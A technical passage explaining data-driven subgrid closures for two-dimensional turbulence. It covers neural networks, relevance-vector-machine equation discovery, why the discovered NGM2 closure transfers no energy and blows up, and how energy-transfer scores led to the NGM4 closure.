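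Retraining still needs some DNS data from the new flow. That is a modest demand at 128,000 but an impossible one for the atmosphere.

### Training with less data

Guan, Subel and colleagues (2022), in *Learning physics-constrained subgrid-scale closures in the small-data regime*, looked for ways to reduce the amount of training data needed. They ran five versions of stirred two-dimensional turbulence at a Reynolds number of 20,000. A network trained on 2,000 well-spaced snapshots gave stable LES and reproduced extreme vorticity values better than the dynamic Smagorinsky closure did. With only 50 snapshots, the smallest resolved eddies had far too much energy. Taking 2,000 snapshots from the same short stretch of DNS as those 50, spaced 40 times more closely, did not improve the results because neighbouring snapshots were almost identical. The main computing burden in training is therefore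 running a long enough DNS.

A simpler test showed that the network had been using the extra data partly to learn that $\Pi$ rotates with the flow. Guan and colleagues trained a network on a pair of counter-rotating vortices that moved around the square without turning, then rotated the pair by 90 degrees. The true $\Pi$ rotates too, because the equations of motion have no preferred direction, but the network wrongly gave the $\Pi$ for two vortices that had each shifted sideways.

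One remedy was to add copies of each snapshot rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Another was to build the symmetry into the network's filters. Guan and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the loss for errors in the total enstrophy transfer, which combines the structural and functional approaches. Each of these made LES stable with only 50 training snapshots, and the symmetric filters plus the penalty worked best. Offline, none of them beat the plain network trained on 40 times as much data.

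### Network closures in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to make networks usable outside the flows they were trained on. *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models* (2025) presents a closure for ocean eddies and tests it in a realistic ocean model. Other groups have stopped training on the subgrid stress. Some train networks to predict how the coarse flow evolves as a whole, and others adjust a closure until the LES has the same long-term statistics as the DNS.

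In the October 2025 version of their paper on the new equation, Jakhar and colleagues still listed three weaknesses of networks trained on filtered DNS: they need many snapshots, they are hard to interpret, and they do poorly on flows unlike their training data. They added that the newer approaches can share the last two. They had a reason to stress these problems because they were promoting an alternative, but the experiments at Rice show the first and third quite clearly. The second follows from the size of the networks, since a physicist can't tell from 927,041 weights what the small eddies do or which part to correct when a simulation fails.

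### Equation discovery with the relevance vector machine

Equation discovery also learns from filtered DNS, but it produces a short formula. The "AI" in the title of the Chicago paper is an equation-discovery algorithm based on sparse regression, a statistical method that fits data using as few terms as possible. The algorithm doesn't use a language model and includes no knowledge of fluids.

The researchers first write down a library of candidate terms. For the subgrid stress, these are mostly products of velocity derivatives, such as $(\partial\bar u/\partial x)^2$ or $(\partial\bar u/\partial x)(\partial\bar v/\partial x)$, where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the two components of the filtered velocity. In 2023, Jakhar and colleagues used a library of 546 candidates for the stress. They rescaled every candidate to a mean of zero and a variance of one, because high-order derivatives can be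 much larger than low-order ones.

With the candidates computed at every grid point, the search becomes a linear regression,

$$\mathbf{t} = \Phi\mathbf{w} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mathbf{t}$ lists the true values of one stress component at $N$ points, $\Phi$ has one column per candidate, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights to be found. Ordinary least squares would generally give all 546 candidates a nonzero weight, including those that match the data only by chance.

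The relevance vector machine (RVM) gets rid of most of them. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, starts from the assumption that each weight is probably near zero, and lets the data decide how near. Formally, weight $i$ has a Gaussian prior distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda_i$, so a large $\lambda_i$ holds the weight close to zero. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule gives a new Gaussian distribution for the weights, with covariance $\Sigma$ and mean $\boldsymbol\mu$:

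$$\Sigma = \left(\frac{\Phi^{T}\Phi}{\sigma^2} + \Lambda\right)^{-1}, \qquad \boldsymbol\mu = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\Sigma\,\Phi^{T}\mathbf{t},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$. The best estimate of a weight is $\mu_i$, and its uncertainty is $\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}$. The algorithm then updates the priors and the noise,

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \frac{\gamma_i}{\mu_i^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{\|\mathbf{t}-\Phi\boldsymbol\mu\|^2}{N-\sum_i\gamma_i}, \qquad \gamma_i = 1-\lambda_i\Sigma_{ii},$$

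and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The factor $\gamma_i$ runs from 0, when the prior alone fixes the weight, to 1, when the data do. For a useless candidate, $\lambda_i$ grows without limit, the weight goes to zero, and the algorithm drops the term.

The closure searches add a threshold, $\alpha$, for how uncertain a term's weight can be. The algorithm removes every term whose uncertainty exceeds $\alpha$, refits the rest, and repeats until no remaining term exceeds it. A higher $\alpha$ keeps terms with more uncertain weights, so the formula gets longer and its error smaller.

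### A toy example

Suppose there are 100 data points and three uncorrelated candidates, A, B and C, rescaled as above. Least squares gives them weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.03 and leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Each weight then has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{100} = 0.02$.

For uncorrelated candidates, Tipping's updates remove a term if its least-squares weight is smaller than its standard error. C's least-squares weight is 1.5 times its standard error, so C survives, although the updates roughly halve its weight. The uncertainty, $\sqrt{\Sigma_{ii}}$ as a percentage of the weight, is 1% for A, 4% for B and about 90% for C.

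Now set $\alpha$ to 2%. B and C fail. Without them, the part of the data that they explained counts as noise, which rises from 0.2 to 0.54. This raises the uncertainty of A to 2.7%, so A fails as well and no formula is left. Higher thresholds give longer formulas:

| Threshold α | Terms kept | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 0 |
| 3% | A | 0.9655 |
| 10% | A and B | 0.9952 |
| 100% | A, B and C | 0.9953 |

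The correlation rises steeply with $\alpha$ and then levels off. Modellers call this an L-curve and choose the formula at its elbow. Here that formula is A plus B, since adding C improves the correlation by only 0.0001.

Real searches give similar curves. In the 2023 study by Jakhar and colleagues, the correlation stayed at zero for small $\alpha$, jumped above 0.8 with one or two terms, then rose slowly towards 1 while the number of terms grew exponentially. For two-dimensional turbulence, the curve had two elbows close together, at one term and at two, and they chose the second because its result was more consistent. The elbow's position also depends on the score being plotted, so using a different score can lead to a different formula.

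The method needs very little data. Jakhar and colleagues used 100 snapshots and found that a single one gave practically the same formula, since one snapshot contains thousands of points and the formula has only a few weights. But the RVM can only return a weighted sum of terms already in the library. If the right term is missing, it returns the best fit it can make from the others.

### An equation for ocean eddies

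The first closure found this way was for ocean eddies between 10 and 100 km across, which most climate models cannot resolve properly. Zanna and Bolton found it with the RVM in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures* (2020). They simulated a wind-driven ocean in a square basin 3,840 km wide and 500 m deep, on a 3.75 km grid. They then took 1,000 snapshots, four days apart, smoothed them with a Gaussian filter 30 km wide, and moved them to a 30 km grid.

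They searched for the force that the small eddies exert, $S_i = -\partial\tau_{ij}/\partial x_j$, and allowed only candidates that cannot add net momentum to the ocean. At a low threshold, the algorithm chose one term for each component of the force, which explained about 20% of the variance. At a higher one it chose three, which explained 51% to 56%. The six weights in the two components were close enough in size for Zanna and Bolton to replace them with a single constant $\kappa$:

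$$\mathbf{S} \approx \kappa\,\nabla\cdot\begin{pmatrix}\omega^2-\omega D & \omega\tilde D\\ \omega\tilde D & \omega^2+\omega D\end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial y}+\frac{\partial\bar v}{\partial x}, \quad \tilde D = \frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial x}-\frac{\partial\bar v}{\partial y}.$$

Here $\omega$ is the vorticity of the filtered flow, and $D$ and $\tilde D$ measure how the flow deforms the fluid. With six more terms, the formula would have explained up to 80% of the variance, but the researchers preferred the shorter version.

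Zanna and Bolton noted that their result was related to the nonlinear gradient model. Writing NGM2 in the same variables shows how closely. For an incompressible flow and a filter of variance $V$, which is $\Delta^2/12$ in the earlier notation, NGM2 gives

$$\mathbf{S} = -\frac{V}{2}\,\nabla\cdot\left[\begin{pmatrix}-\omega D & \omega\tilde D\\ \omega\tilde D & \omega D\end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12\left(\omega^2+D^2+\tilde D^2\right)I\right],$$

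where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two formulas differ only in the part that pushes equally in all directions, and in an incompressible flow that part merely changes the pressure.

The constant also fits if 30 km is the standard deviation of the Gaussian filter and coarse-graining averages over 30 km boxes. The filter and the boxes then have variances of 900 and 75 km², so NGM2 predicts $\kappa = -975/2$ km², or $-4.875\times10^8$ m². The search gave $-4.87\times10^8$ m². The agreement is this close partly by luck, because the six separate weights varied by about 14%.

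The online test used a different ocean model with a 30 km grid. At full strength, the formula made the simulation unstable, and Zanna and Bolton got stable runs only after multiplying its output by 0.5, a factor they found by trial and error. The weakened formula raised the coarse model's kinetic energy about halfway to that of the fine-grid simulation. A hand-made formula that Zanna had published with James Anstey in 2017 did just as well, because the two formulas have the same effect on vorticity in this model.

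Zanna and Bolton also trained a convolutional network on the same data. At full strength the network made the flow too energetic, but multiplying its output by 0.7 brought the kinetic energy to within about 5% of the fine-grid value. They concluded that a network might be more stable than a formula. The equation search had in effect rediscovered a closure from the 1970s and its instability. Jakhar and colleagues identified the cause of that instability three years later. Zanna reports in *Data-driven equation discovery ocean model* that a later equation-discovery closure improved the mean flow and energy of the MOM6 ocean model.

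### Searching without a fixed library

Ross and colleagues (2023) removed the need to list every candidate term in advance. Jakhar and colleagues describe the method as a combination of genetic programming and linear regression. Genetic programming builds many random formulas from simple ingredients, such as velocity and vorticity, and operations such as multiplying and taking derivatives. It keeps the formulas that fit best, then changes and recombines them to make the next generation. Linear regression then sets the coefficients. The search can therefore reach complicated terms without a library of every possible term, which would be unmanageably large.

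Ross and colleagues tested the result in an idealised two-layer ocean. They trained closures on a flow full of eddies and then ran them in one dominated by jets. Their networks were stable and accurate in the eddy flow but did poorly in the jet flow. The discovered formula performed as well as the networks in the eddy flow and better than them in the jet flow.

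## Why the discovered equation blew up, 2023 to 2024

Zanna and Bolton had found an unstable formula using one simulated ocean and one filter, so both its form and its instability might have been specific to that case. Jakhar and colleagues repeated the search on six flows with four types of filter, in a study posted as a preprint in 2023 and published in July 2024. Three of the filters gave the same formula every time. Every simulation they ran with it blew up, and they showed what the formula lacked.

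### One formula from six flows

Three of the flows were stirred two-dimensional turbulence, two at a Reynolds number of 20,000 and one at 100,000. The stirring had four waves across the square in two of them. In the third, which was one of the flows at 20,000, it had 25 waves in each direction and filled the flow with small vortices. The LES grids had between 32 and 256 points along each side.

The other three flows were Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a warm floor and a cool ceiling make fluid rise and sink in plumes. The Rayleigh number, which measures the strength of the heating, varied by a factor of 40. The Prandtl number, the ratio of viscosity to heat conduction, was 7 or 100. Small eddies carry heat as well as momentum, so an LES of convection also needs a closure for the subgrid heat flux,

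$$J_i = \overline{u_i\theta} - \bar u_i\bar\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the departure of the temperature from its profile in still fluid. The grid was finer near the floor and ceiling. On an uneven grid, filtering before taking a derivative gives a different result from filtering after it, so the researchers filtered the convection flows in the horizontal direction only.

The team built a library of 546 candidates for the stress and another of 614 for the heat flux, both with derivatives up to eighth order. The stress library included the terms in NGM2, the ingredients of an eddy viscosity and all of Zanna and Bolton's candidates. The team scored the formulas on 20 snapshots it had not used in the search.

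In the two-dimensional flows, the algorithm chose two terms for each stress component. For $\tau_{xx}$ they were $(\partial\bar u/\partial x)^2$ and $(\partial\bar u/\partial y)^2$, with nearly equal coefficients, which is NGM2. In convection it chose one term, because the other arises only from vertical filtering. Written as $\Delta^2/n$, the discovered stress coefficients had these average values of $n$:

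| Filter | Coarse stirring, Re 20,000 | Fine stirring, Re 20,000 | Coarse stirring, Re 100,000 | Convection, three flows | NGM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11.7 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 10.6 to 11.0 | 12 |
| Box | 11.4 | 11.0 | 11.4 | 9.9 to 10.4 | 12 |
| Gaussian, then box | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Sharp cutoff | No consistent formula | No consistent formula | No consistent formula | No consistent formula | Does not exist |

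The coefficients barely depend on the fluid or the flow, but they are all slightly larger than NGM2's. Jakhar and colleagues found that the gap shrinks as the filter narrows, as one would expect if it comes from the terms of order $\Delta^4$ and higher that NGM2 leaves out.

The stress from the discovered closure had a pattern correlation with the true stress of about 0.99 in two-dimensional turbulence and about 0.9 in convection. The heat flux closure had the same form, $J_i = (\Delta^2/12)(\partial\bar u_i/\partial x)(\partial\bar\theta/\partial x)$, with correlations mostly between 0.8 and 0.95. Choosing the heat flux closure took some judgement because the L-curve had two elbows in two of the three convection flows. This time the researchers took the formula at the first elbow, because only that formula recurred in every flow.

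A formula made of velocity gradients could also be a numerical artefact, because the errors of common grid methods have a similar form. The team therefore computed derivatives with spectral methods, which avoid such errors. They also repeated the search without moving the data to the coarse grid and found the same formula.

### Why a search on the stress ends at NGM2

The subgrid stress is a covariance: it measures how $u_i$ and $u_j$ vary together over the neighbourhood that the filter averages. Suppose the velocity changes almost linearly over that neighbourhood, so that at a small displacement $\mathbf r$ it is $u_i + r_k\,\partial u_i/\partial x_k$. Then

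$$\tau_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x_l}\,\overline{r_k r_l} = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial u_j}{\partial x_k}.$$

The last step holds because the filter's average of $r_k r_l$ is its variance, $\Delta^2/12$, when $k = l$, and zero otherwise. Replacing the true gradients with filtered ones, which gives NGM2, changes the result only at order $\Delta^4$. The derivation does not involve viscosity, heating or stirring, which explains why the coefficients were so similar in all six flows. Jakhar and colleagues point out that the derivation applies to the filtered product of any two quantities, whether or not they describe a fluid.

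The relevance vector machine minimises the squared error in the stress. A formula with a correlation of 0.99 already accounts for $0.99^2$, or about 98%, of the variance. All the other candidates together can therefore account for at most the remaining 2%, and a method that favours short formulas stops before adding them.

Using a smaller library did not change the result. The team also fitted only the part of the stress that can transfer energy, using three libraries built from the resolved strain and rotation rates, with as few as three candidates. Each library included an eddy viscosity, but the algorithm always returned the corresponding part of NGM2 instead.

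### No energy transfer in two dimensions

The researchers ran large-eddy simulations (LES) with the discovered closures on 18 combinations of flow and grid, and every run blew up. To find out why, they compared the energy transfer predicted by the formula with the true transfer. In two-dimensional turbulence, the predicted transfer was exactly zero at every point.

A short proof shows that it must. Let $A$ be the matrix of filtered velocity gradients, $A_{ij} = \partial\bar u_i/\partial x_j$. NGM2 is then $\tau = (\Delta^2/12)AA^T$, and the strain rate is $S = \tfrac12(A + A^T)$. Their product gives the energy transfer:

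$$P = -\tau_{ij}S_{ij} = -\frac{\Delta^2}{24}\left[\mathrm{tr}(AA^TA) + \mathrm{tr}(AA^TA^T)\right] = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2A^T).$$

The two traces are equal because moving the last factor of a product to the front, or transposing the whole product, does not change its trace.

By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, every $2\times2$ matrix satisfies $A^2 = (\mathrm{tr}A)A - (\det A)I$. In an incompressible flow, $\mathrm{tr}A = \partial\bar u/\partial x + \partial\bar v/\partial y = 0$, so $A^2 = -(\det A)I$. Therefore

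$$P = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,(\det A)\,\mathrm{tr}(A^T) = 0.$$

Take, for example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}7&0\\0&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad AA^T = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&10\end{pmatrix},\qquad S = \begin{pmatrix}1&2.5\\2.5&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The trace of $A^2A^T$ is $7(1-1) = 0$. Multiplying the stress and strain entry by entry and adding the products also gives $5 + 2.5 + 2.5 - 10 = 0$.

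The proof fails in three dimensions, where $A^2$ need not be a multiple of the identity. If a flow squeezes the fluid along one axis at a rate of 2 and stretches it along the other two at a rate of 1, the trace is $1 + 1 - 8 = -6$, and NGM2 drains energy. If the flow reverses, NGM2 returns energy.

In two-dimensional NGM2, the direction of greatest stress is always at 45 degrees to the direction of greatest stretching, so $P = -2as\cos2\theta$ is zero. Eyink had already proved this with the same theorem in *A Turbulent Constitutive Law for the Two-Dimensional Inverse Energy Cascade*. In the example, the greatest stretching is at about 34 degrees to the horizontal and the greatest stress at about 79.

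Eyink connected this result with one from the physicist Robert Kraichnan in 1971. Waves exchange energy in threes. Suppose one has wavenumber $k$ and gains energy $T_k$, while the other two share a different wavenumber $p$ and together gain $T_p$. Conserving energy requires $T_k + T_p = 0$, and conserving enstrophy requires $k^2T_k + p^2T_p = 0$, so both gains are zero. The inverse cascade therefore needs eddies of distinctly different sizes, but NGM2 uses only gradients of the filtered flow. Eyink then included second derivatives of the velocity and found two more terms in the stress that can transfer energy, publishing a way past the limits of NGM2 well before anyone searched for one by machine.

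Enstrophy behaves differently. NGM2 gives

$$P_Z = -\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial\bar\omega}{\partial x_j}A_{jk}\frac{\partial\bar\omega}{\partial x_k},$$

which is positive where the flow squeezes the fluid along the vorticity gradient. With the matrix above and a vertical vorticity gradient of 1, it equals $\Delta^2/12$. In the two-dimensional tests, its correlation with the true enstrophy transfer was above 0.95. Nadiga (2008), in *Orientation of Eddy Fluxes in Geostrophic Turbulence*, had found a related agreement in a simulated two-layer ocean. The transport of vorticity by small eddies was most often perpendicular to the large-scale vorticity gradient, contrary to what an eddy viscosity assumes, but it lined up closely with the transport from NGM2.

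Jakhar and colleagues credit earlier papers by Chen and colleagues (2003 and 2006) and Nadiga (2008) with the finding that NGM2 captures the transfer of enstrophy but none of the energy transfer. They connected this finding to equation discovery. The true energy transfer comes entirely from the small part of the stress that NGM2 misses, so a search that scores equations on the stress gives almost no reward for capturing that part.

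### Does the missing transfer explain the blow-up?

Jakhar and colleagues say the missing energy transfer is the likely reason for the instability in two dimensions. They inferred this from offline comparisons and did not run a simulation that restored the transfer and changed nothing else.

Two decades earlier, Bouchet had also found that the closure exactly conserves the energy of the large eddies, but attributed the instability to the closure's negative viscosity in the stretching direction (*Parameterization of two-dimensional turbulence using an anisotropic maximum entropy production principle*).

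If the strain rate in the stretching direction is $\sigma$, the negative viscosity has size $\sigma\Delta^2/12$, and a wave with wavenumber $k$ aligned with that direction grows at the rate $\sigma k^2\Delta^2/12$. The shortest wave on the Chicago group's grids has $k = 2\pi/\Delta$, so without ordinary viscosity it grows at roughly $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.3, times the strain rate for as long as it stays aligned. The filter width $\Delta$ cancels out, so a finer grid does not reduce this factor, which is consistent with the blow-ups at every resolution.

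The waves can grow with very little energy. Because enstrophy is $k^2$ times energy, moving 0.01% of the energy to waves 100 times shorter doubles the enstrophy. A simulation can therefore fill with intense small-scale motion even while the closure conserves energy exactly.

Bouchet also built a closure that kept the smoothing in the squeezing direction, removed the negative viscosity and held the total energy constant. It ran stably and matched high-resolution simulations better than Smagorinsky's closure. A closure with no net energy transfer can therefore be stable, so the missing transfer is probably only part of the reason NGM2 blew up. NGM2 both amplifies short waves and cannot drain their energy, and the 2024 study does not separate the effects of these two faults.

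The Taylor series is also inaccurate for short waves. Nadiga and Bouchet (2012), in *The Equivalence of the Lagrangian-Averaged Navier-Stokes-α Model and the Rational LES model*, describe a closure that replaces the Taylor approximation of the Gaussian filter, $e^{-s}\approx 1-s$, with $1/(1+s)$. For the shortest wave on the Chicago group's grids, the Gaussian factor is 0.19. The Taylor approximation gives −0.64, which has the wrong sign, and $1/(1+s)$ gives 0.38. Nadiga and Bouchet cite simulations of flow in a closed cavity at a high Reynolds number in which NGM2 blew up, even with Smagorinsky's closure added, while the version with $1/(1+s)$ ran without trouble.

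### Why convection failed too

The zero-transfer proof does not cover the convection flows, because the researchers filtered them in one direction only. With horizontal filtering, NGM2 keeps half its terms and gives

$$P = \frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,(\det A)\,\frac{\partial\bar u}{\partial x}.$$

For the example matrix, this is $-7\Delta^2/12$. Vertical filtering would add $+7\Delta^2/12$, bringing the total to zero. Without vertical filtering, energy moves in both directions, and NGM2 captured kinetic energy transfer fairly well, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.99.

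Jakhar and colleagues found a weakness in a different quantity, the rate at which the potential energy of warm and cool fluid moves between resolved and unresolved scales. This rate depends on the vertical subgrid heat flux. The correlation was at least 0.75 where the energy went to the small scales. Where it came back, which is called backscatter, the correlation was as low as 0.15 on the coarsest grid and never higher than 0.76. Guan and colleagues' networks for two-dimensional turbulence had also blown up when they reproduced backscatter poorly, so poor backscatter is a plausible explanation here. But this explanation rests on elimination, since the other offline scores were good, and Jakhar and colleagues call for more investigation.

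### The "true" stress depends on the filter

The algorithm fits whatever stress the researchers supply, and this stress depends on how they filter the DNS. Applying a Gaussian filter and then a box filter adds their variances, so the coefficient in the table rises from about $\Delta^2/12$ to about $\Delta^2/6$. Each value is correct for its own filtering, but a closure learned from data filtered one way would give about twice or half the stress in data filtered the other way.

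The search failed with the sharp wavenumber cutoff, where the correlation stayed below 0.4 however many terms the formula had. NGM2's coefficient is the variance of the filter's weights, and this filter has no definite variance. In one dimension, its weights are $\sin(\pi r/\delta)/(\pi r)$, where $\delta$ is the LES grid spacing. They alternate in sign and shrink only as $1/r$, so multiplying them by $r^2$ to calculate the variance gives oscillations that grow with distance.

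With a Gaussian filter, most of the stress comes from motions that remain in the filtered flow (the Leonard part of the stress), so the resolved gradients predict it well. A sharp cutoff leaves no trace of the waves it removes, and Jakhar and colleagues suspect that no short combination of terms in their library can represent the resulting fine-grained stress.

The Rice group also could not successfully train convolutional networks on data from the sharp filter, although networks trained on Gaussian-filtered data worked well. Ross and colleagues succeeded with both networks and equation discovery after replacing the sharp edge with a gradual decay. A closure for a sharp filter may still exist despite the failed searches, since an eddy viscosity can run stably with an equally low correlation and the team did not try their low-scoring formulas in an LES.

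In an idealised test, researchers can pick one filter and use it throughout. For real applications, Jakhar and colleagues see the lack of a unique true stress as a major weakness of offline learning and a reason to train closures within a running simulation.

### The proposed remedies

Jakhar and colleagues suggested adding physics to the loss function, so that a formula with the right stress but the wrong energy transfer scores poorly. The network studies at Rice had already tested a similar approach with enstrophy. This change is hard to make in the relevance vector machine, whose mathematics assumes a squared error, but easier in genetic programming.

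The team was not sure, however, that the loss was to blame, because the Rice network had essentially the same squared-error loss, yet its LES were stable and its energy transfers accurate. That network had also learned its own filters from the data and did not have to be short, so it could use its many weights to fit the last few percent of the stress. The problem might therefore be the library or the preference for short formulas. To improve the library, the team proposed letting candidates evolve during the search, borrowing patterns from trained networks, and adding terms that depend on earlier states of the flow.

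The selection criterion also needed attention, because an L-curve drawn for the stress reaches its elbow at NGM2 without showing that the energy transfer is zero. Scoring the energy transfer as well would expose the problem immediately. Tapio Schneider, the journal's editor, wrote in *Equation discovery for subgrid scale closures* (2024), a summary for the journal's publisher, that constraints on energy transfer would probably force higher-order terms into the formula, even though those terms hardly change the squared error.

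The team had tried such terms before the journal version appeared. In *Learning Stable and Generalizable Closed-form Equations for Geophysical Turbulence*, an abstract for a March 2024 physics conference, Jakhar, Mojgani and colleagues reported that LES with higher-order terms were stable and did at least as well as traditional closures. They took those terms from the Taylor series and did not report finding them through a search.

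## A search that also required the right energy transfer, 2025

Eighteen months after that abstract, the team reported a search that identified higher-order terms from the data. Jakhar and colleagues posted the preprint on 5 September 2025 and revised it on 1 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2026) published the final version as *Analytical and AI-Discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-Scale Closure for Geophysical Turbulence*, article 064201 in volume 136 of *Physical Review Letters*.

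All three had worked at Rice University. The University of Chicago describes Jakhar as a former visiting PhD student who now helps run an energy start-up that uses AI. Guan was a postdoctoral researcher at Chicago and has since moved to Union College in Schenectady, New York. Hassanzadeh, the senior author, is an associate professor of geophysical sciences and of computational and applied mathematics. The US National Science Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the work.

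The team released its equation-discovery code, its data and the solver for the simulations, *Py2D*, which is on GitHub under the group's account, envfluids. Py2D users set a flow's Reynolds number, stirring, drag and rotation, and pick a closure by name. The options include NGM2, NGM4 and NGM6 as well as Smagorinsky's and Leith's closures, so other groups can rerun the comparison.

### Four stirred flows

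All four test flows are two-dimensional turbulence in the usual square with joined edges. In dimensionless units, their vorticity obeys

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial t}+u_j\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{Re}\nabla^2\omega-f-r\omega-\beta v.$$

The term $f$ is the steady stirring. The drag, $-r\omega$, acts on eddies of every size but matters most for the largest. The inverse cascade carries energy to those eddies, and viscosity has little effect on them, so without drag the energy would accumulate there.

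The last term represents the planet's rotation, whose local effect strengthens towards the pole. $v$ is the northward velocity, and $\beta$ is how quickly that effect strengthens with distance north. A parcel of fluid that drifts north loses some of its own spin, and when $\beta$ is large enough, the flow forms jets that run east and west.

Jakhar and colleagues varied $\beta$ and the wavelength of the stirring. Cases 3 and 4 have the shorter wavelength, and in the main tests their LES grid has 512 points along each side, compared with 128 for cases 1 and 2. The filter width is twice the grid spacing, so it is 1/256 of the side of the square in cases 3 and 4 and 1/64 in cases 1 and 2.

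The group's companion studies use flows of the same family and show the usual range of settings. In *Prediction of Extreme Events in Multiscale Simulations of Geophysical Turbulence*, Guan, Amoudruz and colleagues (2026) stir the fluid with 4, 10 or 25 waves across the square and set $\beta$ to 0, 20 or 50. Their DNS has 1,024 points along each side at a Reynolds number of 20,000 and 4,096 points at 300,000. In *Semi-analytical eddy-viscosity and backscattering closures for 2D geophysical turbulence*, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025) give the stirring as $f = k_f(\cos k_f x + \cos k_f y)$, where $k_f$ is the number of waves, and use a drag coefficient of 0.1.

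### A library of 930 terms

The team smoothed the DNS with a Gaussian filter and moved the result to grids 4 to 64 times coarser. They used 100 snapshots for the equation search and 20 from a separate set for testing. On a grid with 128 points along each side, 100 snapshots contain about 1.6 million values of each stress component. The team searched separately for each of the three components in each flow and repeated the searches for several grid sizes.

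Every candidate in the library has the form

$$\left[\frac{\partial^{\,a+b}A}{\partial x^a\,\partial y^b}\right]^{p_1}\left[\frac{\partial^{\,c+d}B}{\partial x^c\,\partial y^d}\right]^{p_2}\left[\frac{DC}{Dt}\right]^{p_3}.$$

$A$ and $B$ each stand for one of the two filtered velocity components, and the powers $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ can be 0, 1 or 2. The total number of spatial derivatives is at most eight. This rule produces 930 terms, compared with 546 in the earlier library for the stress.

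The last factor is new. The derivative $DC/Dt = \partial C/\partial t + \bar u_j\,\partial C/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which $C$, either the vorticity or a component of the strain rate, changes for an observer drifting with the fluid. Jakhar and colleagues included it to allow for memory. Once the small eddies are eliminated from the equations of motion, the motion of the large eddies can depend on their own past. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism, a method from statistical physics, describes this dependence exactly.

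High derivatives magnify rounding errors. Each derivative multiplies a wave's height by its wavenumber. The shortest wave on a 512-point grid repeats 256 times across the square, so eight derivatives multiply its height by $256^8$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ would grow to nearly 2,000. The team therefore computed the derivatives with extra digits, using software that Jakhar wrote for the purpose.

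The units of the stress restrict the weights before any fitting. Stress here has units of velocity squared, so a product of two velocity derivatives with $n$ derivatives in total needs a weight with units of length to the power $n$. If the filter width is the only length that matters, the weight must be a pure number times $\Delta^n$. With up to eight derivatives, the library can represent a closure of this kind up to order $\Delta^8$.

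### Where the physics entered

The 2024 study had proposed changing the loss function, but the 2025 search did not change it. The relevance vector machine still fitted the weights by minimising the squared error in the stress, a calculation that does not include energy.

Jakhar and colleagues changed how they chose among the formulas they obtained at different thresholds. Earlier studies had scored each formula by the pattern correlation between its stress and the true stress. The new study added three correlations for the energy transfer $P$: one for the total transfer, one for forward transfer (from resolved to unresolved eddies) and one for backscatter. The separate scores matter because a closure can get one direction right and the other wrong. Because $P$ combines all three stress components, the new scores also test the three formulas together.

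The toy example with candidates A, B and C shows how such a score can move the elbow of an L-curve. In that example, the elbow fell at A plus B, which already had a correlation close to 1 with the data. Suppose only C transfers energy. The correlation for energy transfer is then 0 without C and close to 1 with it. A plain average of the two correlations rises from about 0.5 to about 1 when C is added, so the elbow moves to A plus B plus C.

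### The two L-curves

When the researchers plotted the stress correlation alone against the threshold $\alpha$, they got the same kind of curve as in the earlier studies. No terms remain when the threshold is below 1, and the elbow is at NGM2 for all three stress components.

With the energy scores included, the curve has no elbow at NGM2, which transfers no energy in two dimensions. It keeps rising until the formula includes terms with second derivatives of the velocity, and the new elbow is at NGM4. Loosening the threshold further gives NGM6, which hardly improves the score. Jakhar and colleagues saw the same pattern in all four flows and at every LES grid size they tried.

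NGM4 is also on the old curve, where its stress correlation of more than 0.99 puts it on the flat part beyond the elbow. The regression therefore produces NGM4 at that threshold whichever score the researchers plot, and they need the energy scores only to choose it over NGM2. The abstract's claim that the additional terms emerge only when energy transfer is considered is true of the final choice of formula but not of the regression. A group at Georgia Tech later found the same terms without an energy criterion.

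The team designed the new criterion knowing what was wrong with NGM2, so it was not neutral. Any score that rewards energy transfer would reject that formula, but it would not necessarily favour NGM4. The regression had added the second-derivative terms because they made a small contribution to the stress, and they turned out to supply much of the missing energy transfer as well.

### The NGM4 formula

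The chosen closure is

$$\tau_{ij}=\frac{\Delta^2}{12}\,\frac{\partial\bar u_i}{\partial x_k}\frac{\partial\bar u_j}{\partial x_k}+\frac{\Delta^4}{288}\,\frac{\partial^2\bar u_i}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l}\frac{\partial^2\bar u_j}{\partial x_k\,\partial x_l}.$$

The part with first derivatives is NGM2. It compares the slopes of two velocity components, meaning how fast each changes from place to place. The added part compares their curvatures, or how fast the slopes themselves change. To compute it, one takes each second derivative of $\bar u_i$, multiplies it by the same second derivative of $\bar u_j$, and adds up the products. For the stress component $\tau_{xx}$, the whole formula is

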